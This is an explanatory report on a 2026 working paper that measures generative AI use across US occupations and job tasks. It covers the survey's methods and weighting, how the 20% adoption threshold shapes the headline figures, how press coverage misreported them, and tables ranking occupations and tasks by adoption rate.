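# The 2026 study that found generative AI in use across 80% of US occupations

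## What is the study, and what does a reader need to know first?

Generative AI is artificial intelligence, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that produces text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. Its effect on wages, employment and productivity depends largely on which parts of people's work it does. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this for the United States. In four quarterly rounds of a national survey, from August 2025 to May 2026, they asked nearly 14,000 workers which tasks they do in their jobs and which of those they regularly use generative AI for.

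In more than 80% of occupations, and for more than 40% of job tasks, at least a fifth of workers use generative AI. In most of these occupations and tasks, fewer than half do.

The authors call this pattern "widespread but shallow". The 80% is a share of occupations, not workers. An occupation counts toward it whether 21% or 85% of its workers use the technology. Among all US workers, 45% used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026.

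### Authors, funding and versions

Alexander Bick is a senior economic policy advisor at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, one of the twelve regional banks of the US central bank. Adam Blandin and Tyler Schumacher are at Vanderbilt University, and David Deming is an economist at Harvard University and the dean of Harvard College. Bick, Blandin and Deming began asking Americans about generative AI in August 2024, and they post updated results on a public Harvard website, the *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. The tracker and the new study both use data from the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64 that has run since 2020.

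The Walmart Foundation and Harvard Business School's AI Institute helped pay for the work, as did a joint grant from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, which does research and makes grants on inequality and economic growth, and the Russell Sage Foundation, which funds social science. No AI developer is among the funders, although Deming and OpenAI staff co-wrote a 2025 study of ChatGPT conversations, and the new paper criticizes that study's method. The St. Louis Fed published the paper with the usual notice that the views are the authors' own, but press coverage has sometimes treated it as a finding of the Federal Reserve.

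The study is a working paper, a draft that economists circulate for comment before a journal publishes it, so its text has changed slightly between versions. The first version is dated April 27, 2026. Ten days later the paper was on the program of a Stanford conference that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main network of American academic economists, lists as *AI and Economic Measurement, Spring 2026*. A summary appeared on the San Francisco Fed's website on July 7. In August the St. Louis Fed and the NBER both released the paper in their working paper series, and the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a European network, has also issued it. On September 1 the authors explained the results to general readers in a St. Louis Fed blog post with the same title as the paper. A week later Equitable Growth reprinted the post and released the full paper.

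The headline finding is the same in every version, but some of the changes matter to anyone reading an older copy. In the July summary, Bick and colleagues wrote that predictions of AI's reach explain about half of the variation in use "across workers". In the August text, the predictions explain about half of the variation between occupations and less than a tenth of the variation between individual workers. The July summary also reported that people in some occupations use AI mainly for work that needs high expertise, while people in others use it mainly for work that needs little. The August abstract doesn't include that result.

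### Why economists study tasks and not only jobs

Most jobs consist of many tasks, and a new technology seldom does all of them. The standard example is the bank teller. *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) recounts how American banks installed automated teller machines in the 1970s and 1980s. The machines took over dispensing cash, but the number of branches grew, and so did the total number of tellers, who now spent their time explaining financial services to customers. Teller employment did fall later, as banking moved online. Someone who asked in 1975 whether a machine could replace a teller would have missed how the job was going to change.

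In "The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (2003), the best-known version of this idea, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers take over work that follows explicit rules and make people more productive at work that does not, such as solving unfamiliar problems. Bick and colleagues conclude from this line of research that tasks a technology performs tend to lose value in the labor market, while tasks it cannot perform but someone still has to do tend to gain value.

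For example, suppose software can clean and analyze a data set for an economics professor in minutes, a task that once took a research assistant weeks. Skill at doing this by hand will then earn less pay. But the professor can also pursue more projects, and each one still needs someone to choose a question worth asking and to judge whether the answer is believable, so demand for that judgment rises.

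Economists have since refined the argument. *AI and jobs*, a 2025 research review by Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, traces a move from models of the whole economy to models based on tasks and, more recently, on expertise. In the expertise models, it matters which of a worker's tasks the technology removes. According to the Congressional Research Service, wages can rise if the technology takes over the tasks that require the least expertise, and can fall if it takes over those that require the most. If the professor no longer had to clean data, fewer people would be able to do the remaining job, whereas many more could do it if the technology took over the judgment instead.

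Earlier software needed explicit instructions, so rule-following work was automated first. Generative AI learns from examples instead, the Congressional Research Service notes, so it can be used for less routine work such as writing, programming and medical diagnosis. Economists' earlier lists of which tasks computers put at risk therefore don't carry over to generative AI, and new research is needed to find out what it does.

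The survey question on tasks does not separate uses of AI that seem to replace a person's work from uses that seem to assist it. A professor who has a chatbot write an entire literature review and a professor who has it check a draft for errors would both say that they use AI for research. The data cover where people use AI in their work, not whether a task will gain or lose value as a result. Bick and colleagues write that their simple economic model is not designed to settle that question.

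### Occupations, tasks, adoption and exposure

The US government's Standard Occupational Classification gives every occupation a code. The code for economics professors is 25-1063, and the 25 stands for educational instruction and library occupations, one of 22 major groups. The study uses codes like this to choose which tasks to show each person. It reports results by occupation using the somewhat coarser list from the Current Population Survey (CPS), the government's monthly household survey. The CPS puts professors of all subjects in one group, so there is no separate figure for economics professors.

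O*NET, a Labor Department database, describes what people do in different occupations. Its most specific entries are 19,530 statements about the work of particular occupations, which come from surveys of people in those occupations. Many are long and technical. One uses about thirty words to describe measuring the spacing and position of elements on a printed page with a printer's ruler or layout software. O*NET links these statements to 2,040 shorter descriptions called detailed work activities. The statement about the printed page, for example, is linked to "Proofread documents, records, or other files to ensure accuracy." Bick and colleagues call the detailed work activities "tasks", although O*NET uses that word only for the longer statements. For economics professors, one of the ten most important of these activities is "Research topics in area of expertise."

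The 2,040 tasks fall into 332 intermediate work activities, such as "Edit written materials or documents." These fall into 37 broader activities, such as analyzing data and working with computers, and those into nine very general ones. The 40% in the headline refers to the 2,040 detailed tasks, while most of the study's comparisons with other sources use the 332 groups.

The occupation adoption rate is the share of workers in an occupation who say they use generative AI for their job. The task adoption rate is the share of workers performing a task who say they regularly use generative AI for that task. In a group of ten economics professors who all do research and grade student work, three might use AI only for research and three others only for grading. The occupation adoption rate would then be 60%, but the rate for each task would be only 30%. This is one reason the study's figures for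 occupations are so much higher than its figures for tasks.

An exposure score is a prediction of how much AI could affect an occupation or a task, made without observing whether anyone uses AI there. In a widely used version, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2024) counted a task as exposed if they judged that a language model could at least double a worker's productivity at it. For the professor's research, exposure is therefore a judgment about what the software could do, while adoption is a count of the people doing such research who have started using it.

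Exposure and actual use can differ widely. Exposure scores suggest that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use generative AI at work, but in the survey 16.8% did. Equitable Growth's column points to the sensitive records these jobs involve as a possible reason. Adoption can also be slow. Electric motors made far more productive factory layouts possible, but the change took decades because firms had to build the new factories first, according to the Congressional Research Service. It expects AI to spread faster because much of the relevant work already happens on computers.

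### What earlier methods left out

Before this study, researchers had three main sources on what AI does at work. The simplest is the general usage survey. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) found that in late 2024 nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, and that 23% of those with jobs had used it for work at least once in the previous week. Because these surveys cover both users and non-users, they are well suited to measuring how many people use AI, but they provide much less information about what people use it for. Earlier rounds of the RPS showed that writing was the most common use of AI, but an economics professor, a paralegal and a marketing manager all write for quite different purposes.

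Exposure scores provide the detail that usage surveys lack. Researchers can compute them for every occupation, and in some versions for every task, without fieldwork. But the scores are predictions, and everyone who does the same work gets the same score. An economics professor who uses AI every day gets the same score as a colleague who never uses it.

Chat logs, the conversations that AI companies store, record how people actually use AI. Researchers have sorted conversations with Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot into O*NET activities. Google has done the same for Gemini, using nearly 15 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026. TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs* reports that activity appeared in 68% of detailed occupations, but that in the median occupation with any recorded use, it passed Google's threshold for only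 21% of tasks.

These percentages measure something different from the survey's 80% and 40%, though they also suggest broad reach and uneven depth. A company's logs cover only people who use its product, so they can't be used on their own to work out what share of an occupation's workers use AI. The logs also seldom indicate the user's occupation. For example, when an economics professor asks for help with a data set, the request belongs under "Research topics in area of expertise" in O*NET's scheme. A program that has only the text may well classify it as data analysis, which is not on O*NET's list for economics professors.

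Before this study, nobody had asked a sample of the whole American workforce, including people who never use AI, about AI use task by task. Comparing use across occupations was less new. Ilse Lindenlaub and colleagues (2026) had already done so for Germany, using a representative survey from 2024, and they too found that exposure scores predict AI use only moderately well. Task-level figures had been hard to collect largely because no one will read through 2,040 tasks in an online survey. Bick and colleagues therefore showed each worker only the ten tasks that O*NET ranks as most important for his or her occupation.

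## How did the researchers find out what workers use AI for?

The researchers have to find workers to survey and learn what each one does for a living before they can show each of them a list of ten tasks. They do all of this in one online questionnaire, which takes about ten minutes.

### Recruiting the respondents

Qualtrics, a large commercial survey company, runs the RPS for the researchers. It can reach about 15 million people in the United States who have signed up to answer surveys for pay. Other companies manage the panels these people belong to, and Qualtrics distributes surveys across them, according to Bick and Blandin (2022) in *Employer Reallocation During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025) report in *Generative AI in the Labor Market* that each valid response costs the researchers $5.50, of which the respondent receives $1.65 to $2.75, so a wave of about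 5,000 responses costs less than $30,000.

The main alternative is a probability-based panel, whose organizers pick members at random so that everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. These panels cost much more. Bick and Blandin report that in 2022 two of them charged around $40,000 for a ten-minute survey of 1,500 people, while Qualtrics charged $7,500.

People who join paid panels are not a random sample of Americans. To bring the sample closer to the population, the researchers set quotas for sex, age, race and ethnicity, education, marital status, number of children, household income and region. A 50-year-old panel member in Ohio, for example, can take part if the wave still needs people aged 45 to 54, Midwesterners and so on. Late in a wave, few quotas remain open and responses come in slowly, so in the survey's early years Bick and Blandin often told Qualtrics to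 ignore some quotas. Under the rules they describe, nobody could answer two waves in a row, but they had no way to check whether someone came back later. The nearly 14,000 workers in the new study may therefore include a few people twice.

Before the survey starts, Maria has to promise to answer thoughtfully and honestly. Qualtrics drops anyone who won't promise or who finishes in less than half the typical time. Its staff then review the responses and discard any that look suspicious. In their earlier paper on the same survey, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming put the share discarded in this review at around 10%. The researchers also check free-text answers for signs that a bot wrote them. They found fewer than ten such cases per survey in 2024, although better language models may since have made bots harder to spot this way.

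### Weighting the sample to match the population

Even with quotas, the people who answer differ somewhat from the population. Across the study's four waves, 31.1% of respondents had no education beyond high school, compared with 36.3% of adults of the same ages in the CPS, and 32.0% lived in households with incomes of up to $50,000, compared with 23.8% in the CPS. The researchers correct for such differences by giving some people's answers more weight than others'. They calculate the weights by raking, a method that W. E. Deming and F. F. Stephan published in 1940.

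Raking corrects one characteristic at a time. To correct education, the researchers would multiply the weight of everyone with a high school education or less by 36.3/31.1, or about 1.17, and the weight of everyone else by about 0.92. The education shares would then match the CPS. Next, they would correct income by lowering the weights of people from poorer households. But many of these people also have little schooling, so this would push the share with a high school education or less back below 36.3%. The researchers would repeat the two corrections until both education and income match the CPS.

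In the actual survey, Bick and colleagues do this for 48 characteristics and combinations of characteristics, such as education by sex, with 295 categories in total. The characteristics include employment status and broad occupation. Maria's graduate degree tends to lower her weight, because the sample has too many people with degrees, but living in the Midwest tends to raise it.

### From a job title to ten tasks

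Maria next types her occupation into a box, following instructions to be specific (for example, "high school teacher" instead of "teacher"). As she types, suggestions appear from a list of more than 40,000 job titles, and she picks "economics professor".

About 40% of workers choose one of these suggestions. The other 60% go to an automatic coder from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research agency. The coder uses each person's job title and industry to find the five most likely occupations, and the person chooses among them. About 7% of this second group choose "none of the above". The researchers drop these people, about 4% of all employed respondents, from the sample.

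A worker's listed occupation determines which tasks the survey shows them. If it listed Maria as a high school teacher, she would see ten tasks from the wrong job, and her use of AI in research might not appear in the data. Letting workers make the final choice of occupation reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

Bick and colleagues next choose the ten most important tasks. O*NET has importance ratings only for its longer statements, not for the shorter, detailed tasks. Workers in each occupation score every statement from 1 to 5, and O*NET converts the average to a scale from 0 to 100. Bick and colleagues transfer these scores to the tasks. A task linked to one statement takes that statement's score, while a task linked to two statements with scores of 80 and 70 gets their average, 75. The ten tasks with the highest scores go on the list.

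O*NET lists fewer than ten tasks for 57 occupations, so workers in those occupations see a shorter list. This affected only about 50 respondents per wave in August and November 2025. Another limitation is that 25 occupations have no importance scores.

### The questions about tasks and AI

Maria now sees her ten tasks, one of which is "Research topics in area of expertise." Suppose the others include teaching courses, writing tests and grading student work. The survey asks her to select "all the activities that you personally perform as part of your job", and she ticks six.

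The part of the survey about AI opens with a definition of generative AI that gives ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Midjourney as examples. The researchers included the names because they thought some people would know the products better than the term. The first question is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The researchers copied its wording from a question about computers that workers first answered in the CPS in 1984.

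Maria answers yes. Later the six tasks she ticked appear again, with the question "For which of these activities do you regularly use Generative AI?" She ticks research and writing tests.

James, an invented colleague, ticks five tasks, including research, and says he doesn't use generative AI for his job. He doesn't get the last question, which is only for AI users. The researchers record that he uses AI for none of his five tasks, so he still counts when they calculate the adoption rate for each of those tasks.

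The word "regularly" appears only in the last question. Someone who has asked a chatbot for help at work twice this year could say yes to the first question and then tick no tasks, which would raise the adoption rate for their occupation but not for any task. The survey doesn't define "regularly", so one person may take it to mean every day and another once a month.

### Two quantities: adoption and task share

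From these answers, Bick and colleagues calculate two numbers for every task *t*. The first is the task adoption rate:

*a_t* = workers who regularly use generative AI for task *t* ÷ workers who perform task *t*

The second is the task share, which describes how much of the economy's work consists of the task:

*ω_t* = number of times workers tick task *t* as part of their job ÷ number of times they tick any task

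All the counts use the survey weights. Each tick counts as one worker-task pair, so Maria adds six pairs to the data and James adds five.

Suppose the only other respondent is Priya, a market research analyst, and all three workers have the same weight. Priya ticks four tasks, none of which is research in an academic field, and uses AI for three of them. The three workers ticked 15 tasks in total. Maria and James both do academic research, and one of them uses AI for it. The adoption rate *a_t* for this task is therefore 50%, and its task share *ω_t* is 2/15, or about 13%.

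Multiplying the two numbers gives the share of all work in which AI assists with that one task, here 1/15. Adding up these products for every task gives 5/15, so AI assists with a third of the tasks these three people perform, although two of the three use AI for their jobs. The four waves of real data contain 55,634 pairs, not counting workers who ticked only one task.

### How consistent are the answers?

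On average, workers said they perform 4.7 of the tasks on their list, and 99% said they perform at least one. If they were ticking boxes at random, the results for a given task or occupation would change a good deal from one wave to the next. To check this, Bick and colleagues calculated the correlation between the results of the November 2025 wave and those of each of the other three. A correlation of 1 would mean that the results of two waves fit a rising straight line perfectly, and 0 would mean that they have no straight-line relationship.

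| What the researchers compared | Correlation between waves |
|---|---|
| Average number of tasks workers perform in each occupation | 0.69 to 0.80 |
| Each task's share of all tasks performed | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| Adoption rate of each occupation | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| Adoption rate of each task | 0.73 to 0.76 |

These comparisons group tasks into O*NET's 332 broader categories rather than using its 2,040 detailed tasks. The correlations show that the differences in AI use between occupations and between tasks are mostly real patterns in people's answers. Figures for single occupations and tasks are less certain, since some come from as few as 20 answers.

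But comparing waves can't reveal an error that occurs in all of them. If managers exaggerate their AI use in every wave, the estimates will be consistent but too high. Detecting this kind of error requires evidence from outside the survey.

### Is the online panel representative?

People who answer online surveys for about two dollars may use AI either more or less than other people of the same age, education and occupation. Weighting can't correct a difference that the researchers don't observe.

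The RPS has had a similar problem before. In 2020 and 2021 its respondents were less likely to have a job than people in the CPS. Bick and Blandin found that weighting by demographic characteristics didn't help much, leaving the employment rate 5.7 percentage points too low on average. They reduced the gap to 0.5 points by also weighting on recent employment and layoff figures from the CPS. There are no official figures on AI use by task to weight on.

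Bick and colleagues reply that the survey has matched better-established sources wherever they could compare them. During the pandemic, its estimate of the share of adults at work differed from the CPS estimate by 1.0 percentage point on average. The Census Bureau's own rapid online survey was off by 1.2 points, and a probability-based panel at the University of Southern California by 4.3 points. The RPS estimate was close partly because its weights include employment data. In the new study, the researchers also compare the industries people work in, which they did not use for recruitment or weighting. The correlation with the CPS is 0.86 before weighting and 0.94 after.

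In the working paper version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) report that they put their AI questions to a different online panel in December 2024 and found very similar adoption rates. They also found that ChatGPT use in the RPS was in line with other surveys, including a Pew Research Center survey that recruits people through randomly chosen addresses and includes people without internet access.

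This makes a large error in the overall adoption rate unlikely. It is weaker evidence for the task figures, because neither comparison covered the ten-task questions, which the researchers introduced only in August 2025. The sample may also lean toward likely AI users. The best-paid respondents earn somewhat more than their counterparts in the CPS, even after weighting, and among college graduates, the most over-represented field of study is computing, mathematics and statistics. Bick and colleagues had found in 2024 that higher-paid workers were quicker to adopt AI, so the figures may be slightly too high.

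### Can people report their own AI use accurately?

The researchers don't observe anyone at work, so they know only what workers like Maria remember and choose to report. Their main answer to this concern in the new study is that results from different survey waves agree. This is good evidence against careless answering, but not against a shared tendency to exaggerate or hide AI use.

Small changes in wording can also have large effects. In July 2020 the researchers ran two versions of the RPS at the same time. The first employment question in one version was whether people had a job. In the other, it was whether they had done any work for pay or profit, as in the CPS. The employment rate was 57.7% in the first version and 61.9% in the second. Some people who had done paid work apparently didn't think of it as having a job. So the researchers now copy the wording and order of CPS questions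 as closely as they can.

The researchers found a similar effect for AI in an experiment in August 2025. Until then, they had first asked people whether they had heard of generative AI. When they kept this order for a random group of respondents, 79.6% said they had heard of it. They first asked another group whether they used it, and non-users could then say that they didn't because they had never heard of it. In this group, 88.4% had heard of it, and reported use was also higher. Bick and colleagues suggest that some people in the first group had guessed that saying no would shorten the survey. Adjusting the 2024 figures for this raised reported use by five or six percentage points.

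Workers still have some incentive to deny using AI, because those who do so skip the questions about products, tasks and time saved. More workers ticked one task (14.8%) than any other number. Some may really do only one of the ten things on their list, but others were probably in a hurry.

### AI that people don't notice

Many workers use generative AI without opening a chatbot. For example, an email program may suggest the end of a sentence, and the person typing may not think of this as using AI. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that the survey captures only the use people are aware of, so they call their estimates a lower bound on adoption.

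This is correct for unnoticed AI. But the survey could also overstate use, for example if respondents exaggerated or the panel had too many AI users, so its figures aren't a true lower bound. It would be safer to say that they measure deliberate, noticed use, and that total use, including AI built into other software, is probably higher.

### Work outside the ten tasks

Suppose James starts using a chatbot to write recommendation letters, a task that isn't among the ten on his list. He would count as an AI user in his occupation, but this use would not appear under any task. O*NET ranks tasks by importance to the job, and some of the work people most like to hand over to AI may be routine writing that ranks low.

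The researchers agree that the survey "omits a meaningful share of work", but argue that this does not seriously distort the mix of tasks. To test this, they assigned every worker in the CPS all the tasks that O*NET lists for their occupation, and calculated each of the 332 task groups' share of the total. They then did the same for the RPS, using only the tasks that respondents saw. The correlation between the two sets of shares is 0.88, so task groups that are common when the full lists are used are mostly common in the shortened lists too.

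This test is limited because both sides of the comparison take their tasks from O*NET, and neither uses respondents' answers about what they do. The result shows that cutting the lists to ten tasks leaves the overall mix of work roughly intact. It can't show whether people use AI more or less for the missing tasks than for the listed ones, because the researchers didn't ask about the missing tasks.

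### No measure of time for each task

The survey doesn't record how long people spend on each task. If Maria spends 20 hours a week on research and one hour writing tests, each task still counts once. Bick and colleagues note that their task shares may therefore miss differences in how much working time each task takes. Similarly, in the adoption rates, Maria counts as using AI for research whether she uses it for ten minutes a week or ten hours.

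Bick and colleagues ask about time only for the job as a whole. They ask AI users how many days they used it for work in the previous week, and for how long on an average day. The answer options for the second question range from less than 15 minutes to more than four hours. They also ask people to imagine the same week without AI and estimate how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work. From Maria's answers, the researchers could estimate how much of her week involves AI, but they could not tell how much of that time went to research and how much to writing tests.

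## What does “80% of occupations and 40% of tasks” mean?

Both headline percentages use a cutoff of one worker in five, and a different cutoff would change them considerably. Neither is a simple count of job titles or tasks.

### The 20% threshold

Press reports have often left out the threshold. Dolan (2026), in *How workers are actually using generative AI on the job*, wrote that more than 80% of occupations and 40% of tasks have "at least some workers" using the technology. If one user were enough to count an occupation, the figure would be 100%, because every occupation has some users. The lowest rate is 5.3%, among animal caretakers. *Generativní AI zasáhla většinu profesí. Ale málokdo využívá její plný potenciál*, Nová's article for a Czech computing magazine, opens with both figures and mentions the threshold only further down.

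Bick and colleagues included the threshold of "at least one in five workers" in their July summary but left it out of the conclusion of their August paper, where they write that generative AI "reaches over 80% of occupations and over 40% of tasks".

Nothing in economics makes 20% a natural cutoff, and the paper introduces it only as an example. It also includes a chart of the full range of adoption rates, based on all four waves together:

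| Share of workers using AI | Occupations | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10% | 0.8% | 25.7% |
| 10 to 20% | 17.9% | 31.2% |
| 20 to 30% | 12.7% | 21.6% |
| 30 to 40% | 13.7% | 10.5% |
| 40 to 50% | 14.8% | 8.1% |
| 50 to 60% | 14.2% | 2.7% |
| 60 to 70% | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| 70 to 80% | 14.9% | none |
| 80 to 90% | 0.8% | none |

The columns don't add to exactly 100% because of rounding. Occupations' rates are spread fairly evenly between 10% and 80%, so the average for all workers is a poor estimate of the rate in any particular occupation. By contrast, more than half of tasks have rates below 20%.

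Adding up the rows above a given cutoff shows how the headline would change with a different threshold:

| Share of workers who must use AI | Occupations that count | Tasks that count |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% | 99% | 74% |
| More than 20% | 81% | 43% |
| More than 30% | 68% | 21% |
| More than 50% | 40% | 3% |
| More than 70% | 16% | none |

The figure for tasks depends much more on the choice of threshold than the figure for occupations does, at least for thresholds up to about 30%. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% halves the figure for tasks but lowers the figure for occupations by about a sixth. With equally round thresholds, the study could have reported that AI use is common in three quarters of tasks or in a fifth of them.

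### Large occupations count for more

According to the note under the chart, Bick and colleagues weight each occupation by the number of people in it. "80% of occupations" therefore means occupations that together hold about 80% of workers, not 80% of all job titles.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers in four occupations. Seventy are cashiers, and each of the other three occupations has ten workers. If half of the cashiers use AI and nobody else does, one occupation in four passes the threshold, but the share weighted by employment is 70%, and 35% of workers use AI.

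The weighting affects both ends of the real distribution. Five occupations have adoption rates above 80% and only two have rates below 10%, yet each group makes up 0.8% of the total because about the same number of people work in each. In a plain count of job titles, the first group would be two and a half times as large as the second.

Weighting occupations by employment can change the result a lot. Google found Gemini activity in 68% of occupations, and those occupations account for just over 88% of US employment, according to TechInformed. The 88% is more comparable to the survey's 80%, which is also weighted, although Google uses a different test for whether an occupation counts. The survey's unweighted figure could be higher or lower than 80%, and anyone can calculate it from the rates for each occupation that Bick and colleagues have posted online. The weighted figure is more useful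 for most purposes because it keeps a rare job from counting as much as a very common one.

Tasks are also weighted by how often they appear in the data, so a task that 500 respondents perform counts ten times as much as one that 50 perform. "40% of tasks" is therefore closer to 40% of all the task selections respondents made than to 40% of the entries in O*NET. It doesn't mean that AI use has passed the threshold in more than 800 of the 2,040 tasks.

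Bick and colleagues also leave out any occupation or task with fewer than 20 observations. This probably removes many of the rarer tasks, because the survey's 55,634 worker-task pairs average only about 27 per task and some tasks are far more common than others. Leaving out rare tasks should not change the headline much, since they would carry little weight anyway. For a task with barely 20 observations, one person's answer moves the adoption rate by about five percentage points, so a task whose true rate is close to the 20% threshold can land on either side of it by chance.

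### How much work does AI assist?

The headline figures don't directly measure how much work is done with AI, because a task that passes the threshold counts in full, including the work of people who do it without AI. Multiplying each task's adoption rate by its share of the work and adding the results gives the share of work done with AI. For Maria, James and Priya, that share was a third.

The chart allows a rough version of the same calculation for the whole country. Each bar gives the share of worker-task pairs that belong to tasks within a ten-point range of adoption rates. Assuming that the tasks in each range have the rate at its midpoint, such as 5% for the range from 0 to 10%, the average is:

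0.257 × 5% + 0.312 × 15% + 0.216 × 25% + 0.105 × 35% + 0.081 × 45% + 0.027 × 55% + 0.001 × 65% ≈ 20%

AI therefore assists in about 20% of worker-task pairs. This estimate is this report's own calculation from the published bars, not a result from Bick and colleagues. Each task is within five points of the midpoint of its range, so the true average for the tasks in the chart must be between about 15% and 25%. The estimate matches the 20% threshold only by coincidence.

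The occupation bars can be used to check the method. Occupations are weighted by their number of workers, so the average of their rates should be close to the share of all workers who use AI. Calculated from the midpoints, that average is 44%. In the survey, 40.7% of workers said they used AI in November 2025 and 45.2% in May 2026, so the approximation seems to work well.

The survey separately estimates that workers spent 6.3% of all work hours using generative AI in May 2026, as reported in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026). One pair in five therefore doesn't mean a fifth of working time. It also doesn't mean that AI performs a fifth of the work, because the survey counts help with a task the same as doing all of it.

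### Why the rates for occupations are higher

No task has an adoption rate above 70%, but occupations employing about 16% of workers do. This is possible because workers in the same occupation can use AI for different tasks, like the economics professors who used it either for research or for grading.

Suppose everyone in an occupation performs the same five tasks, and 30% of them use AI for each task. If the same people use it for all five, the occupation's adoption rate is 30%. But if using AI for one task were unrelated to using it for another, about 17% of workers (0.7⁵) would use it for none of the five. The occupation's adoption rate would then be 83%, even though the rate for each task is still 30%.

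Real occupations fall somewhere between these two cases, because people who use AI for one task are more likely to use it for others. Bick and colleagues conclude that the occupations with the most AI use have several tasks with moderately high rates of use, rather than a single task for which nearly everyone uses it. Most workers in these occupations use AI for at least one of those tasks.

### 45% of workers, not 45% of adults

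Reports on the study often include a second figure, the 45% of employed people aged 18 to 64 who used generative AI for work in May 2026. Nordqvist states it correctly, but Nová gives it as a share of all Americans in that age group.

Whether the 45% refers to workers or to all adults makes a large difference. In the CPS, about 74% of people aged 18 to 64 had a job during the months of the study. If 45% of those workers used AI for work, they made up about a third of all adults in that age group. For 45% of all adults in the group to use AI at work, about 61% of workers would have to use it.

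Among all adults aged 18 to 64, 62% used AI, whether for work or anything else, and 55% used it outside work. About 7% therefore used it only for their jobs. These percentages exclude everyone aged 65 or over, including people who are still working.

The 45% also covers a single month, while the occupation and task rates combine answers from August 2025 to May 2026. It had fallen to 40.5% by August 2026, according to Harvard University's tracker.

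### "Widespread but shallow"

Bick and colleagues call generative AI use "widespread" because people use it in a large share of occupations and tasks, but "shallow" because use is far from universal in most of them.

On average, AI is used in one worker-task pair in five. 43% of tasks pass the 20% threshold, but fewer than 3% pass the 50% threshold. In many tasks and occupations, people who use AI work alongside others who do the same work without it. The average would be the same if everyone used AI for the same fifth of tasks and nobody used it for the rest, but then only a fifth of tasks would pass the 20% threshold, and those tasks would also pass a threshold of 50% or 90%.

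The word "shallow" fits tasks better than occupations. Among the tasks that pass the 20% threshold, 93% have adoption rates below 50%. The occupations that pass it are split almost evenly, with 41.2% of all occupations between 20% and 50% and 39.9% above 50%. The statement that fewer than half of workers use AI in "most" of these occupations is correct, but only by about one percentage point, and a small rise in adoption would reverse it. If the occupations below 20% are included, fewer than half of workers use AI in 60% of occupations.

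About 40% of workers are in occupations where more than half of people use AI, and in the occupations where it is most common, more than three quarters do. Bick and colleagues wrote in their blog post that AI adoption "runs shallow almost everywhere", which is true of tasks but too strong for occupations. The figures also contradict Dolan's stronger claim that fewer than half of workers use AI even in jobs where it is common.

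The title of Nová's article translates roughly as "Generative AI has reached most professions. But few people use its full potential." But the adoption rates measure how many people use AI, not how well or how intensively they use it. By the study's definition, adoption would be "shallow" in an occupation where 30% of workers used AI all day, but not in one where everybody used it for a minute a day.

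Other readers have taken the study as a forecast about jobs. In *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren't Taking Your Job Anytime Soon*, a piece for The New Republic, Potts (2026) presents the study as evidence that AI at work falls short of the industry's claims, "for now". The adoption rates show that many workers don't yet use AI, but they can't show whether jobs are safe. The survey asks only employed people about AI use at work, so workers who were replaced with AI and haven't found another job would not appear in either the 80% or the 40%. Low adoption today is also a weak guide to later years, and Bick and colleagues expect use within occupations and tasks to deepen if workers keep learning from experience.

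## Which occupations and tasks use AI most and least?

Computing, management and professional workers use generative AI the most, and people who do hands-on or face-to-face work use it the least. More than three quarters of workers use AI for their jobs in each of the ten occupations with the highest adoption rates, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the ten with the lowest.

### Occupations

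Bick and colleagues rank occupations by adoption rate, leaving out any with fewer than 20 respondents across the four waves:

| Highest rates | % using AI | Lowest rates | % using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 87.3 | Animal caretakers | 5.3 |
| Information security analysts | 85.4 | Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6 |
| Network and computer systems administrators | 82.4 | Licensed practical and vocational nurses | 10.4 |
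| Computer programmers | 81.2 | Painters and paperhangers | 10.4 |
| Public relations specialists | 80.4 | General maintenance and repair workers | 11.2 |
| Personal financial advisors | 79.7 | Fast food and counter workers | 11.3 |
| Chief executives | 79.7 | Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 11.3 |
| Software developers | 78.8 | Other installation and repair workers | 13.1 |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 78.7 | Janitors and building cleaners | 13.8 |
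| Computer and information systems managers | 78.2 | Stockers and order fillers | 14.8 |

Six of the ten occupations with the highest rates of AI use are in computing. The other four mostly involve writing, analyzing or advising, and public relations specialists use AI at about the same rate as software developers. Most of the lowest rates are in cleaning, repair, food service and care. Receptionists are also among the lowest even though they work at a desk, and their rate is far below what exposure scores predict.

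A separate Gallup survey found a similar pattern, with AI use less common in retail, health care and manufacturing, according to KSL, a Utah news outlet. Gallup recruits its panel at random, so its results don't depend on people who sign up for paid online surveys. But the survey compares industries rather than occupations, and a hospital employs accountants as well as nurses.

Among occupations between the extremes, the rate of AI use is 70.9% for special education teachers, 34.4% for insurance claims clerks, 30.1% for customer service representatives, 26.7% for data entry keyers and 18.1% for bank tellers. Bick and colleagues single out these occupations because their rates differ so much from predictions, so they aren't typical of the middle.

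Retail staff are part of sales and related occupations. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's quarterly data, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, this group's rate rose from 33.6% in August 2025 to 45.7% in May 2026, close to the average for all workers. In the same data, the rate in business and financial occupations rose from 54.2% to 60.3% over those months. The ranking combines all four waves, so each occupation's figure is an average over nine months in which use was changing.

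### Tasks

The tasks with the highest adoption rates involve reading, analysis, planning and design:

| Task | % of people doing it who regularly use AI for it |
|---|---|
| Read documents to gather technical information | 61.3 |
| Prepare research reports | 60.7 |
| Design integrated computer systems | 59.5 |
| Analyze data to identify trends or relationships | 57.5 |
| Update knowledge about industry or technology trends | 57.1 |
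| Conduct quantitative failure analyses of operational data | 55.8 |
| Prepare data for analysis | 55.4 |
| Develop marketing plans or strategies | 55.0 |
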